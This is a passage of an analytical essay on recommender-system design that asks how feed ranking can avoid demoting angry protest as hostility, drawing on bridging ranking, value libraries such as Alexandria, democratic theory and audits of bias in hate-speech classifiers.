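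Kreiss and McGregor also criticize the feeling thermometer, the main measure in both feed experiments, because it shows how far apart people are but not what they disagree about. Suppose one party starts trying to overturn elections and its opponents' feelings towards it drop by ten points. A feed that restored those ten points would look like a success. They cite research in which reducing polarization didn't change antidemocratic attitudes, and the PolitiFeed study likewise found no change in support for undemocratic practices.

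The argument gives good reason not to treat every fall in animosity as a gain, but it doesn't show that animosity is harmless or that Black Lives Matter needed it to succeed. Kreiss and McGregor partly acknowledge this, accepting that polarization becomes dangerous when groups no longer tolerate each other or trust each other to hold fair elections. The political scientist Henry Farrell (2024), in *Platforms, Polarization and Democracy*, agrees with much of their view of equality but stresses this danger. He argues that people needn't like each other, but they must share a belief in the electoral process and in the willingness of losing parties to leave office.

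### Whether bridging avoids the problem

Some researchers would rather reward what brings people together than penalize hostility. Ovadya and Thorburn (2023), in *Bridging Systems*, use "bridging" for anything that increases mutual understanding and trust across divides. Engagement ranking places a post high in a user's feed if similar users liked it, whatever other people thought. In the simplest kind of bridging-based ranking, a post ranks high if people who usually disagree with each other like it.

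Suppose the feed scores each post by its approval in two equally large groups and keeps the lower figure.

| Post | Approval among the governing party's supporters | Approval among the opposition's supporters | Bridging score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog photograph | 25% | 25% | 25 |
| Hospital complaint | 10% | 60% | 10 |

The complaint would win on average approval, by 35% to 25%, but it loses badly on the bridging score. The formula doesn't penalize anger, so a furious post that both sides liked would do well, which is an improvement on the PolitiFeed rules. But the formula gives the people a complaint accuses, and their supporters, a large say in whether anyone sees it, and someone like Lorde's listener, who couldn't hear a harsh complaint, would get something close to a veto.

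The danger is greatest for small groups. In a town where a minority makes up 10% of the population, suppose 80% of the minority and 5% of the majority approve of a complaint about discrimination, so its bridging score is 5. Engagement ranking would probably still have shown the complaint to minority users, because people like them approved of it, but bridging could push it down even in their feeds. A post attacking the minority would score 0 if half of the majority and nobody in the minority approved of it. Bridging therefore protects a minority from hostile posts but also makes it harder for the minority to be heard.

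The result also depends on which groups the system compares, so whoever chooses the groups decides which complaints count as divisive. Suppose the hospital complaint has 40% approval among people who live near the hospital and 30% among people who live elsewhere. If the system compares those two groups, the complaint scores 30 and ranks above the dog post.

Ovadya and Thorburn reply that bridging aims for understanding and respect between people who continue to disagree, not to remove conflict or make everyone believe the same things. They borrow from peacebuilding the idea of "conflict transformation", which means improving how people conduct a dispute while leaving its substance alone. Hässler and colleagues found that contact was associated with a greater willingness on both sides to work together for change, which makes this aim more plausible.

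The reply answers the charge that bridging's supporters want quiet for its own sake, but a score based on approval would still rank a fair, unwelcome complaint as low as a pointless insult. Ovadya and Thorburn say their simple version leaves out much of what bridging could be, and they also discuss signals from surveys and post content. A survey might ask supporters of the governing party whether the hospital complaint helped them understand why the town is angry. Some would say yes without approving of the complaint, and a score built on their answers would come much closer to the stated aim.

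### From fitting anger to a place in the feed

Arguments for protecting angry posts often conflate three claims that each need their own support: that some anger is fitting, that a ranking system can identify which anger is fitting, and that a feed should therefore show it.

Some anger is fitting if people know about real wrongs and resent them in proportion to their seriousness. Anyone who has told a friend "you're right to be angry" already accepts that anger can be fitting.

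Identifying fitting anger is much harder, because most of what makes it fitting lies outside the post. A current language model could look up whether the hospital closed and who closed it. But it is a moral and political question whether the closure wronged the town or was a painful but fair way to save money for better care elsewhere. Bertram (2019) points out in *Haters gonna hate* that people constantly get angry about losing things they were never entitled to, so judging anger requires an independent theory of what people are owed. The system would also have to know what actually made the writer angry. It would need to know less about this on the view in *Oppositional Anger* (Fakhoury, 2021), which denies that a person's own reason for anger must match the fact that justifies it. Using Cherry's categories would require knowing more about the writer, because they depend on the angry person's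 aims and outlook, and two people might express very different kinds of rage in the same words.

Even if a system could identify fitting anger perfectly, someone would still have to decide which posts belong in the feed. Srinivasan says that angry rhetoric isn't always justified all things considered, even when it is apt. Fitting anger gives other people a reason to pay attention, but it doesn't entitle anyone to their attention. Space in a feed is limited, so every angry post displaces something else, perhaps another fitting complaint. A reader may already have seen ten posts about the hospital. A post can also express justified anger while spreading a false rumour or publishing an official's home address.

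Conversely, a feed may have good reason to show anger that turns out to be mistaken. Readers can't judge a complaint they never see, and early on nobody may know whether it is sound. This supports the more modest conclusion that a platform shouldn't rank a post lower merely because its author is angry. A platform can follow that rule without deciding whose anger is fitting. Piccardi and colleagues moved in this direction when they dropped emotion from their prompts, but a platform that wanted to rank protest higher would need further reasons.

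### Neutrality between causes

People on every political side say they are victims of injustice. Opponents of abortion march against what they regard as killing, and supporters march against what they regard as the state's seizure of women's bodies. Each group thinks the other's anger is misplaced. A neutral platform would apply the same rule to both groups' posts, protecting a post if it objects to a perceived wrong or calls for lawful collective action, whether or not the cause is just. It could score posts by that rule as a separate "civic voice" value.

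Kreiss and McGregor reject this kind of even-handedness in research on polarization, objecting to work that treats all hostility alike, "as if we should equate Black Lives Matter and Stop the Steal", the campaign against the result of the 2020 presidential election. In their view, a movement that seeks political equality has a claim on democratic societies that a movement to preserve a racial hierarchy does not, so treating them alike favours the group that is already dominant. At least part of this is hard to deny, since a group that has suffered more wrongs has more to be angry about, and the same penalty on anger will hurt it more.

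The difficulty is that a platform would have to judge which anger is apt, and Srinivasan's own examples show how quickly such judgements become political. She thinks that Black Americans have a special reason for anger when a young Black person is shot, but doubts that middle-class white men have one when another middle-class white man is harmed. *Amia Srinivasan's contribution to conservative thought* argues that affective injustice fits conservative causes better, and gives the example of a professor urged to apologize for a slur she never used. Srinivasan also describes the anger of Trump voters as a mixture: some is about the loss of a social order to which nobody was entitled, and some is about real economic insecurity but aimed at migrants and minorities. Even a reader who agreed with her would struggle to turn that description into a score for a single post.

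Platforms also change hands, as Twitter did in 2022. A rule that favours causes of greater democratic worth lets each new owner decide which causes those are, and an owner might be someone like Buckley. Neutrality between causes is therefore safer, even for people convinced that some causes are better than others.

A platform that protects anger at injustice need not protect every post that expresses it. Kreiss and McGregor's standard of liberal democracy includes the rule of law, the protection of rights and fair elections, and the platform can hold every side to these. The platform could refuse to protect any post that calls for violence or for stopping other people from voting, whichever party the author supports.

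Stop the Steal is still a hard case. Many who joined its rallies believed the election had been stolen, which would have been a grave injustice if true. Under a neutral rule, a post that repeated the claim and invited people to a lawful rally would count as protest. Kreiss and McGregor would deny that post the standing of a Black Lives Matter post because of what Stop the Steal was trying to do. A neutral platform could reach part of the same result by giving the post the same credit for protest as any other, but lowering it under a separate accuracy score because the claim was false.

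## Choosing which values to include

The first design decision is which values to include in the ranking. For example, a platform that ranks a Stop the Steal post higher for its value as protest and lower for its inaccuracy has included two values, protest and accuracy.

### Lists made only of harms

Platforms under criticism tend to start with what their critics complain about, such as toxicity, partisan animosity and outrage. Suppose a platform gives each of these a small weight, −0.05, and the hospital complaint scores 0.1 for toxicity, 0.4 for animosity and 0.7 for outrage. The penalty for animosity alone left the complaint just above the dog photograph, which scores 0.15, but the three penalties together lower the complaint's score from 0.18 to 0.12 and put it below the photograph.

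A post's best possible score on a harm is zero, and the photograph gets zero on all three because it has nothing to do with public life. Adding a fourth harm could lower the complaint's score but not raise it. The harms also overlap, so one angry sentence lowers the post's score three times. Engagement raises the complaint's score, but only because the complaint attracts replies, which a pointless insult also does. If the platform adds a "civic voice" value with a weight of 0.05 and the complaint gets the full score of 1 on it, the complaint's total rises from 0.12 to 0.17 and it returns to the top. An insult with the same engagement and harm scores stays at 0.12.

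In *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022) argue for including goods as well as harms, because designers may be unable to avoid bad results without also defining good ones. For instance, telling a news service not to promote false stories doesn't tell it which true ones to pick.

### A list compiled by experts

Stray and colleagues also offer a starting list of values. The 21 authors came from universities, civil society and companies including Meta, Google and Spotify. They combined four existing lists, among them a survey of AI ethics documents and a BBC study of its users, and added ideas from other traditions, such as African philosophies that stress the bonds between people. About 40 people from the Partnership on AI, a non-profit association of companies, universities and campaign groups, then rated the values and discussed them at a workshop.

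The resulting list has 31 values, from usefulness and privacy to tradition and meaningful work. Each has an interpretation, possible measures and, in nearly every case, an example of a design that would promote it. The measures for civic engagement include attendance at peaceful demonstrations, so a designer who starts from this list will find protest presented as something good.

The list's main strength is that people who build and study these systems have checked it, but this also limits it, because the result depends on whom the compilers ask. Stray and colleagues report that civic engagement and several other societal values "did not come up as particularly relevant to online platforms" in their survey and reading. A platform that kept only the experts' favourites might drop the value that protects protest. Stray and colleagues also don't rank the values, and they discuss some conflicts,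 such as the one between free expression and safety, but not how all 31 values relate.

### Alexandria, a library of 78 values

In *Alexandria*, Kolluri, Su and colleagues (2025) built a much larger collection and applied it to people's feeds. They pooled about 145 values from six sources: Stray's list, three general theories including Maslow's hierarchy of needs, and studies of Reddit and the Chinese platform Weibo.

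Two researchers first removed values that a model couldn't score from a single post. They dropped "control over your recommender" because it describes a platform, and "diversity of content" because it takes several posts to judge. They also removed values that depend heavily on personal taste, which left 111 values.

The team then turned each definition into an instruction for GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. One definition from the Weibo study described users expressing concern for others' health and happiness, but only in response to certain posts by tourism organizations. The team cut the part about tourism. The model rates each post 0 if the value is absent or unclear, 1 if weakly present and 2 if strongly present.

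Finally, the researchers merged values that often appeared in the same posts. For example, they merged "happiness" into "cheerful". That left 78 values, ten of them from Stray's list, including civic engagement.

To check the ratings, the team had five people rate 30 posts for each of 12 values. The model's ratings matched theirs on whether a value was present in 81% of cases on average, with a low of 69% for "restraint" and a high of 100% for "biological and physiological needs". On the scale from 0 to 2, the model's ratings differed from the group's by 0.45 on average, while a typical human rater's differed from the average of the other four by 0.61. Civic engagement was not among the 12 values, so the model's accuracy in rating it is unknown.

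Users reach the library through a browser extension for X. The extension first offers five varied values, which users can raise, lower or ignore, and then suggests ten more like the ones they chose. Users can also browse all 78 values and set a weight for each, from −1 to 1. The extension collects about 70 posts from the user's feed, the model rates each post on the chosen values, and the extension ranks the posts by the weighted sum of their ratings.

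Suppose a user gives civic engagement a weight of 1, cheerfulness 0.5 and offensive content −0.8. The angry hospital post is rated 2 for civic engagement and 0 for the rest, so it scores 2. The dog photograph is rated 2 for cheerfulness and 0 for the rest, so it scores 1. If the model wrongly rated the hospital post 2 for offensive content because of the author's rage, the post's score would fall by 1.6 to 0.4, and it would rank below the dog photograph.

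Re-ranking takes five to ten seconds. The sum has no engagement term, but X has already chosen the 70 posts, so the extension can't show a protest post that X left out.

In the first of two studies of Alexandria, the researchers interviewed 12 people who tried one of the six sources and then the full library. Ten preferred the library, and several became more aware of what their feeds contained. One participant saw the value "obedient", thought of videos about traditional wives and decided they were "not for me".

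The second study was an experiment with 257 American users of X. The researchers randomly gave 44 of them the full library and the other 213 one of the six sources, then let them adjust their feeds for ten minutes. On average, people re-ranked their feeds about seven times. Those with the library used 49% of its values, and 32% of them used even the least popular value. The researchers conclude that people's needs are varied enough to justify a large library.

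Kolluri and colleagues also found 18 values whose average weight differed significantly between the two conditions, and 17 of these had weaker weights in the full library. Equality, for example, fell from 0.50 to 0.07. They suggest that people with more choice picked more precise values, such as tolerance or compassion. That is plausible, but people with 78 values to set in ten minutes may also have given each one less attention. Better evidence comes from the 84 answers in which people with a single source named something it lacked. Two researchers independently judged that the full library covered what was missing in 55 of these answers.

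The experiment shows that people will use a large library, but it didn't test whether they keep using it or whether their attitudes change. It also suggests that civic content might get little support if each user chose alone. Of the 44 people with the full library, 11 raised civic engagement, 7 lowered it and 26 left it out.

### Schwartz's circle

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz took almost the opposite approach to Alexandria's, with a fixed set of values meant to cover what people in every society care about. His 1992 theory has ten values. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) divides them into 19 and arranges them in a circle. Neighbouring values are usually compatible, while values far apart tend to conflict, because an action that serves one often frustrates the other. Defying authority, for example, expresses the freedom to choose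 one's own actions but conflicts with obeying rules.

The circle has four broad regions. Openness to change is opposite conservation, which covers security, tradition and conformity. Self-enhancement, the pursuit of one's own success and power, is opposite self-transcendence, which covers concern for other people and nature. In a survey of 6,059 people in ten countries, the researchers could distinguish all 19 values and found them in largely the order they had predicted. They used convenience samples, mostly of students.

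A theory like this helps a designer notice which values are missing. If a feed rewards only politeness, respect for rules and social stability, all its values come from the conservation region, and the designer can look at the opposite side of the circle to see what the feed neglects. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues chose Schwartz's values for their feeds partly because the theory includes these tensions between opposing values.

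However, the circle describes people's motives, and scores on posts may not relate to each other in the same way. The value closest to protest is "universalism–concern", a commitment to equality, justice and protection for all. It sits only four places from "conformity–interpersonal", the avoidance of upsetting others, so the theory gives little reason to expect that civility and demands for justice may clash in a feed. Schwartz and colleagues caution that values directly across from each other don't necessarily conflict most strongly.

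The set also leaves out things a feed needs, such as accuracy, but it can be extended. In *Testing and Extending Schwartz Refined Value Theory Using a Best–Worst Scaling Approach*, Lee, Sneddon and colleagues found support in three studies for adding animal welfare.

A designer can combine all three approaches by taking candidate values from the experts' list, checking them against the circle for gaps, and using Alexandria's method to find out which ones a model can score. A political feed might then rank posts on hostility, accuracy, informativeness and civic voice as well as engagement.

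### Aligned, opposed and independent values

Before setting any weights, the designer needs to know how the values on the list relate. Two values are aligned if posts that score high on one tend to score high on the other, opposed if those posts tend to score low on the other, and independent if the two scores are only weakly related.

The designer can check whether two values are aligned, opposed or unrelated by rating a sample of real posts on both and calculating the correlation, which runs from −1 (perfectly opposed) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (perfectly aligned). Two unrelated values can show a correlation of 0.2 or −0.2 by chance in a sample of 100 posts, and about 0.1 or −0.1 in a sample of 400.

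Aligned values partly overlap, so the designer should merge them or divide one weight between them. Otherwise the ranking counts the same quality twice, as it did with animosity and outrage. Opposed values need a deliberate trade-off. Independent values don't conflict within a post, but posts that express different ones still compete for position, since a funny post and an informative one can't both come first.

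For Alexandria, Kolluri and colleagues collected about 480 posts from each of 100 users' feeds, sampled 100 posts for each value, and merged any pair with a correlation of at least 0.6. They point out that such a rule may merge values that some people would consider distinct. Consider eight invented posts, rated from 0 to 2:

| Posts | Hostility | Civic voice |
|---|---|---|
| Four posts about pets and food | 0 | 0 |
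| Two angry calls to a march | 1 | 2 |
| Two partisan rants that mention a grievance | 2 | 1 |

Across all eight posts, the correlation between hostility and protest is 0.64, because posts about pets and food score zero on both. Alexandria's rule would therefore merge the two values and keep whichever came first on the list. If hostility came first, the rule would drop protest as a separate value, and a feed that lowered hostile posts would also lower calls to march. Among the four political posts, however, the correlation is −1. A designer should therefore calculate the correlation separately for political posts and have a person review each pair of values before merging them.

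### What different views of democracy ask for

Correlations can't determine which values a feed should serve, and people who care about democracy disagree about this. *On the Democratic Role of News Recommenders* (Helberger, 2019) describes four views of democracy and what each would require of software that selects news. The last column shows how each view applies to the angry hospital post.

| View | What the system favours | Tone | The angry hospital post |
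|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal | What each reader chooses, plus the main issues at election time | Up to the reader | Goes to readers who want such posts |
| Participatory | A fair picture of society's main viewpoints, and encouragement to take part | Varied, sometimes emotional and rousing | Ranks high, because it invites people to act |
| Deliberative | Equal space for different groups, and views that challenge the reader | Rational and open to consensus | Ranks below the calm version |
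| Critical | Minority and marginalized voices | Often emotional and provocative | Ranks high if the people affected are rarely heard |

A feed that only reduces hostility comes closest to the deliberative view but adopts only part of it. Deliberative democrats want a rational tone so that people can face opposing arguments, whereas a feed can become calmer just by showing less politics. Proponents of the critical view object to the preference for calm. Helberger describes recommenders that could help readers escape "the muffling standard of civility", which favours people who already know how to sound reasonable to those in power.

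Helberger concludes that no single standard fits every democratic recommender. She discusses the critical view only briefly and doubts that a recommender based on it would develop under normal market conditions. The later article *Algorithmic News Diversity and Democratic Theory* argues that research on news recommenders has relied too heavily on liberal and deliberative theories. It calls for more attention to agonism, which treats political conflict as a lasting and legitimate part of democracy.

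A platform that wants to stay neutral between causes can't adopt the critical view in full, because it would then have to decide who counts as marginalized. It can still accept that heated speech is sometimes appropriate and apply that principle to everyone.

### A working definition of civic voice

None of the three lists has a value that quite fits protest. Alexandria defines civic engagement as "actively participating in community and public life", which covers volunteering at a library but might miss a furious complaint that doesn't ask anyone to do anything. A platform could instead turn the neutral rule for protest into a definition:

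*A post expresses civic voice if it objects to something its author sees as a wrong of public concern, or calls on people to take lawful action together on a public matter.*

A post scores 1 if it describes what happened or what people can do about it, and 0.5 if it is vaguer (for example, "politicians never listen to us"). All other posts score 0, as does any post with a feature from the right-hand column.

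| Compatible with civic voice | Rules out civic voice |
|---|---|
| Rage, grief, swearing and exaggeration | Threats and calls for violence |
| Harsh blame for what an official, party, company or institution has done | Contempt for people because of the group they belong to |
| Calls to march, strike, boycott, vote or attend a meeting | Calls to stop other people from voting, speaking or assembling |

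The rater doesn't judge whether the complaint is true or the cause is just. A score of 0 gives a post no credit for protest, but doesn't remove it or push it down the feed.

The word "lawful" excludes some peaceful protest. Black students who sat at segregated lunch counters in the American South in 1960 were often breaking the law. Under this definition, a post urging people to join them would earn credit for objecting to segregation but not for the call to sit in. In a country that bans demonstrations, the government would decide which calls to protest earn credit, so a platform there should use "peaceful" instead.

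Two invented posts, one from the left and one from the right, come close to the line:

- "Police shot another unarmed kid and the officer is on paid leave. This department is a gang with badges. Courthouse, Saturday noon, be there."
- "The council is putting 300 migrants in the hotel by our school and never asked us. They have sold this town out. Town hall, Thursday, fill the place."

Both posts score 1. "A gang with badges" is a harsh insult, but it attacks a department for its conduct. Many readers will find the second post hostile to migrants, but it accuses the council of making a decision without asking residents. A rater who gave credit to only one of these posts would probably be judging the cause.

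If the first author added "every cop is scum" and the second added "those people are animals", both posts would drop to 0, because neither sentence criticizes anything that anyone has done. Some people will object that police officers chose their job, while migrants are often fleeing something they didn't choose. That may be a good reason to treat the two sentences differently in a platform's hate-speech rules, but not in this score. The rule is hard on a grieving parent who writes the first sentence in a rage, but without it anyone could get extra reach for abuse by adding the time and place of a meeting.

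## Measuring values without mistaking protest for hostility

A platform that has defined civic voice and hostility still has to score millions of posts a day on both. If expressing protest also raises a post's hostility score, the platform will rank protest posts lower even when it has chosen its weights well.

### From a definition to a score

Designers usually turn a value into a score much as Jia and colleagues did for PolitiFeed. They define the quality they want to measure, which social scientists call a construct, and write a codebook for it. People then label posts, and the designers turn the codebook into a prompt for a model and compare its ratings with the human ones.

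A mistake in the codebook carries through to the final comparison. On PolitiFeed, both the human raters and GPT-4 followed the codebook's emotion rule, and the final comparison measured how closely the model agreed with the humans. High agreement therefore shows that the model applies the codebook as people do, but not that the codebook measures hostility. To test the codebook itself, designers could show pairs of posts to people who have never seen it, ask which post is more hostile, and check whether the scores rank the posts the same way.

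Human labels can be unreliable too. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, studied reclaimed slurs, insults that the targeted groups now use to show solidarity or pride. They asked 21 people to judge posts containing a slur against a group they belonged to: Black people, LGBTQIA+ people or women. Each rater saw 100 posts and decided, among other things, whether to report each as hate speech. Agreement ranged from 0.06 to 0.21 depending on the slur, where 1 would be perfect. The raters had no training, and a good codebook might have increased agreement, but a platform can't assume that a few members' judgments represent the whole group's.

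If ten raters split evenly on whether a post is hostile, the designers can record the split instead of forcing a single label. The feed could then apply the full hostility penalty only to posts that nearly all raters label hostile, or that a model trained to predict their votes classifies as hostile.

### How a low error rate can hide a high one

Suppose a platform tests its hostility classifier on 10,000 posts that people have sorted into three groups. The groups don't overlap, so a protest post that is also hostile counts as hostile.

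| Kind of post | Number of posts | Share flagged as hostile | Number flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 500 | 90% | 450 |
| Protest | 200 | 40% | 80 |
| Ordinary | 9,300 | 5% | 465 |
| **All** | **10,000** | | **995** |

The false-positive rate is the share of non-hostile posts that the classifier wrongly flags. Here it is (80 + 465) ÷ 9,500, or 5.7%, which looks low even though the classifier flags two out of every five protest posts.

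Protest posts are too rare to change the overall rate much. It would be 4.9% if the classifier flagged none of them and 7.0% if it flagged all of them. A team that tracked only this rate could push every protest post down the feed and see a rise of about two percentage points.

Changing the weights can't correct such an error. In the earlier example, a weight of −0.1 on a hostility score of 0.4 put the hospital complaint just below the dog photograph. If careful readers had given the complaint only 0.1 for hostility, it would have kept 0.17 points at the same weight and stayed on top, so the mistake was in the hostility score.

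Halving the weight would put the complaint back on top, but it would also raise the ranking score of a real insult with the same engagement and a hostility score of 0.9, from 0.09 to 0.135. Adding credit for civic voice would help more, but only if the classifier recognizes the complaint as protest. A model that mistakes rage for hostility may well also fail to recognize the same post as protest.

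### Posts about experiencing racism

People who describe experiencing racism are reporting a wrong, often in distress, and they may have to repeat ugly words to do it. *Won't you be my neighbor?* (Lee, 2023), a Stanford psychology dissertation, examines what happens to such posts on neighbourhood social media, using data from millions of posts. Both algorithms and human users were more likely to censor posts about racism than posts about bad experiences unrelated to race. Because the comparison posts were also negative, a general dislike of bad news is unlikely to explain the gap.

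A later version of this research, published in 2024, tested five moderation algorithms widely used by major platforms, including what were then the latest large language models. All five disproportionately flagged descriptions of racism as toxic, and human users disproportionately flagged them for removal. In a follow-up experiment, Black Americans who merely saw this kind of suppression thought worse of the community and of their own place in it.

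The researchers then reworded the guideline that users see when they decide what to flag. The new wording made people less likely to silence these posts, whatever their politics. This is encouraging for designers because a guideline is easy to change. The new wording was tested on people, so a platform would have to test separately whether a similar change to a model's prompt has the same effect.

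Such guidelines often cover only tone. BuzzFeed News' *Nextdoor says it supports Black Lives Matter but people say* describes how the neighbourhood platform Nextdoor suspended Deleana Seymour, a consultant in Oakland, for 48 hours. She had written a sarcastic post about people she called "racists on Nextdoor" after they made charged comments about protests. Volunteers flagged it under a rule that conversations should be "civil and respectful". Her post was arguably uncivil, but the rule gave the volunteers no reason to consider what she was objecting to.

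Lee's research concerned removal, and a ranking penalty would be less visible. Bystanders wouldn't see anyone being silenced, so they might not feel the same alienation, but they would also be less likely to hear about the racism.

### Dialect, reclaimed words and quoted abuse

Many classifiers learn from examples to treat particular words as warning signs. The Allen School (2019), the University of Washington's computer science school, reported on its researchers' study of two collections of tweets. In one, the software flagged 46% of inoffensive tweets in African American English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak, but 9% of those in general American English. In the other, the figures were 26% and 5%. A Black protester who writes in this dialect could therefore be about five times as likely to have an inoffensive post flagged because of dialect alone.

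*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati et al., 2025) audited five commercial moderation services in 2024: those of OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and Perspective, from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. One test swapped a single term in otherwise identical sentences, for instance replacing a word for a majority group with one for a minority. In harmless sentences, terms for gay people raised the hate score by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. But terms for Latino people usually scored slightly lower than "white".

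The worst result came from Google's service. The researchers gave it 400 posts about Jewish people, half of them hateful, and it flagged 385.

To find out why the services made mistakes, the researchers read 928 harmless posts that at least one service had flagged. The table shows how common some of the causes were among each service's errors.

| What the post contained | Share of wrongly flagged posts, by service |
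|---|---|
| A description or report involving a group | 9–35% |
| A neutral mention of a group | 6–27% |
| Counter-speech | 6–9% |
| Dialect | 1–7% |
| A reclaimed slur | 0–10% |

Counter-speech means replies that challenge hate, often by repeating its language. Someone who writes "He called my son an animal, and the school did nothing" is quoting abuse to protest it. The table gives shares of the errors, so it doesn't show how often the services flag counter-speech in general.

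The services also missed much of the hatred that was expressed politely. In a set of mostly implicit hate speech, Perspective wrongly flagged only 1.2% of the harmless posts but missed 75.4% of the hateful ones. Among short, explicit posts, it wrongly flagged 42.3% of the harmless ones. Designers therefore can't assume that an error rate measured on one kind of post will hold for another. A feed that relied on such a service might demote an angry reply to a calmly worded racist post but not the post itself.

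Some cases depend on facts outside the text. Chance and colleagues compared Perspective's scores with their raters' decisions. For two of the three slurs, the scores fitted the decisions better when raters assumed that an outsider had written the post. The same words from a member of the group could mean something else. A platform could give the model information about authors, but it would then have to collect or guess their race or sexuality, which has obvious dangers.

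### Whether newer models make the same mistakes

Recent language models can use context that older classifiers ignored. According to the title of Thomas Davidson's 2026 article in *Nature Human Behaviour*, which *Whose Judgments Count?* (2026) cites, such models "can make context-sensitive hate speech evaluations aligned with human judgement". If so, a platform should be able to avoid many of the errors that come from judging posts by single words.

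Hate speech detection varies with the model used. The Annenberg School for Communication's *AI platforms are inconsistent detecting hate speech* describes how Neil Fasching and Yphtach Lelkes compared seven systems, including general-purpose models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3. Some systems flagged content that others accepted, and the disagreements were especially large for certain target groups. A platform that replaces one model with another could therefore change which protests people see, even if it keeps the same weight on each value in its ranking.

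All the models named in that comparison and in Hartmann and colleagues' audit are old by the standards of late 2026, so their error rates can't be applied to current models, which may do much better. But a platform has no good reason to assume the problem has gone away, since the language models in the 2024 research on accounts of racism were new at the time and still made the mistake. It has to test the particular model and prompt it intends to use.

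### Asking separate questions

If designers prompt a model with "How hostile is this post?", the rating depends on what the model treats as hostility. Designers can control what counts by asking about the parts of hostility separately. For political posts, it is especially useful to ask about the emotion, the target, any threat and any factual claim.

The angry hospital post contrasts with this invented one, which contains no anger: "People from the new estate are not like us. They lower the tone of any decent town, and we should keep them out of our schools."

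| Question | Angry hospital post | Calm post about the estate |
|---|---|---|
| How strong is the emotion? | Very strong | Weak |
| Who or what is the target? | A party, for closing a hospital | A whole group, for who they are |
| Does it threaten anyone? | No | No violence, but it calls for exclusion |
| What factual claim does it make? | The party closed the hospital and a neighbour died on the way to another | The group makes towns worse |

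The designer can then define hostility only by whom a post targets and whether it makes a threat. A post might score 1 if it threatens somebody or expresses contempt for a whole group, 0.5 if it insults an individual without criticizing anything that person has done, and 0 otherwise. The hospital post scores 0 and the post about the estate scores 1. With a single question about tone, the hospital post would probably have scored as the more hostile of the two.

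The target of a post's anger needs the most careful wording, because people angry about politics easily move from criticizing a policy ("this closure is a disgrace") to criticizing an official's conduct ("the minister lied to us") to insulting millions of people ("everyone who voted for them is scum"). Only the last counts as contempt for a group, as in the definition of civic voice.

The platform should score the accuracy of the factual claim separately from hostility, as with the Stop the Steal post. It can then also restore a post if a disputed claim turns out to be true.

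The raters in Chance and colleagues' study seem to have reasoned similarly. Their decisions to report a post were more closely linked to whether it used the slur to demean someone, and whether the author was referring to themselves, than to some of its other features. However, they often disagreed on those narrower questions too, so dividing a judgement into smaller questions doesn't make it objective.

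Asking more questions also creates more chances for error. If a model answers each of four questions correctly 90% of the time and its mistakes are unrelated, it gets all four right for only about 66% of posts. A hostility score based only on the answers about the target and the threat needs just two correct answers, which the model gives for 81% of posts. With separate answers, reviewers can see which one was wrong and correct it, which they can't do with a single score of 0.7.

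### Outrage and compassion in Perspective

Jigsaw already scores some of these qualities separately. It first built Perspective to score comments for toxicity, which broadly means rudeness or disrespect likely to make people leave a discussion. It later added experimental scores for other attributes, including some meant for bridging.

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used these attributes to rank real feeds. One of their formulas averages the positive attributes, such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning, and subtracts the average of the negative ones, such as insult, identity attack, alienation and moral outrage. Testing is needed to show how those feeds affected people, but the formula itself affects the ranking of protest posts.

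*Annotator in the Loop* (2024) defines moral outrage as directing anger, disgust or frustration at people who violate ethical standards, which is very close to a definition of anger at injustice. Alienation means treating opponents as less human, as inferior or as not belonging. If the formula used only the seven attributes named above, a post scoring 0.9 for either moral outrage or alienation would lose 0.9 ÷ 4, or about 0.23 points. The marcher's furious post about the hospital would lose as many points as a post calling the marchers vermin, if the second post scored on alienation alone.

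The paper cites research in which people who received approval for expressing outrage expressed more of it later. It also cites research in which readers overestimated how outraged others were, and so came to think that groups were more hostile to each other than they are. These findings are serious reasons to worry about a feed full of outrage, but weaker reasons to rank every outraged post lower, including the first one about a closed hospital.

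The compassion attribute partly offsets the outrage penalty. It covers concern or support for other people's feelings, so a protest post that mourns the neighbour could regain some points. With three positive attributes in the average, a compassion score of 0.7 adds about 0.23, which cancels the penalty. But an angry post that sticks to the facts of the closure gets no such offset, and neither does one whose compassion the classifier misses. A designer could avoid the problem by giving moral outrage a weight of zero and keeping the penalties for insults, identity attacks and alienation.

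Anyone planning to use Perspective will need a replacement almost at once. Jigsaw will close the service after 31 December 2026 and won't help users move to another tool, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. It stopped accepting usage requests in February. A platform that depends on somebody else's classifier should keep its own codebook and a set of human-labelled posts so that it can run the same tests on any replacement.

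### Testing a score before a feed uses it

Matched pairs are a good place to start. The designer writes protest posts and changes only the cause or the political side, keeping the anger, the length and the request the same:

- "I am furious that this government lets clinics end unborn lives. Join Saturday's march to parliament!"
- "I am furious that this government makes women carry pregnancies they don't want. Join Saturday's march to parliament!"

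A classifier that is neutral between causes should give about the same hostility score to two posts that differ only in the cause they support. A single word might have an odd effect, so the designer needs a few hundred such pairs on many subjects. Other sets of pairs can vary only the dialect, or only the strength of the emotion. Hartmann and colleagues found larger gaps in score between harmless sentences than between hateful ones, where the other words had already pushed the score close to its maximum. The test should therefore use lawful, non-hostile protest posts.

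Suppose the average hostility score over 200 pairs is 0.35 for one side and 0.27 for the other. With a weight of −0.1, the first side's posts lose an average of 0.008 points more than the other side's, which changes the order only when two posts have nearly equal scores. With a weight of −1, they lose 0.08 points more, about half of the dog photograph's score. The designer should therefore rerun the ranking and compare the pairs' positions in the feed as well as their scores.

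More elaborate versions vary several features at once. *AI reasoning effort mirrors human decision time on content moderation tasks* (2025) used a conjoint experiment, which builds artificial posts from randomly combined features. People and language models judged which of two posts was more likely to break a moderation policy. A platform could vary cause, dialect, anger and target in the same way and estimate how much each one changes the hostility score.

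Matched pairs can't detect a classifier that is equally unfair to everyone, such as one that flags 40% of protest from every side. The designer therefore also has to measure error rates on real posts, separately for protest and ordinary posts, for each political side, and for dialects and groups that classifiers have treated badly before.

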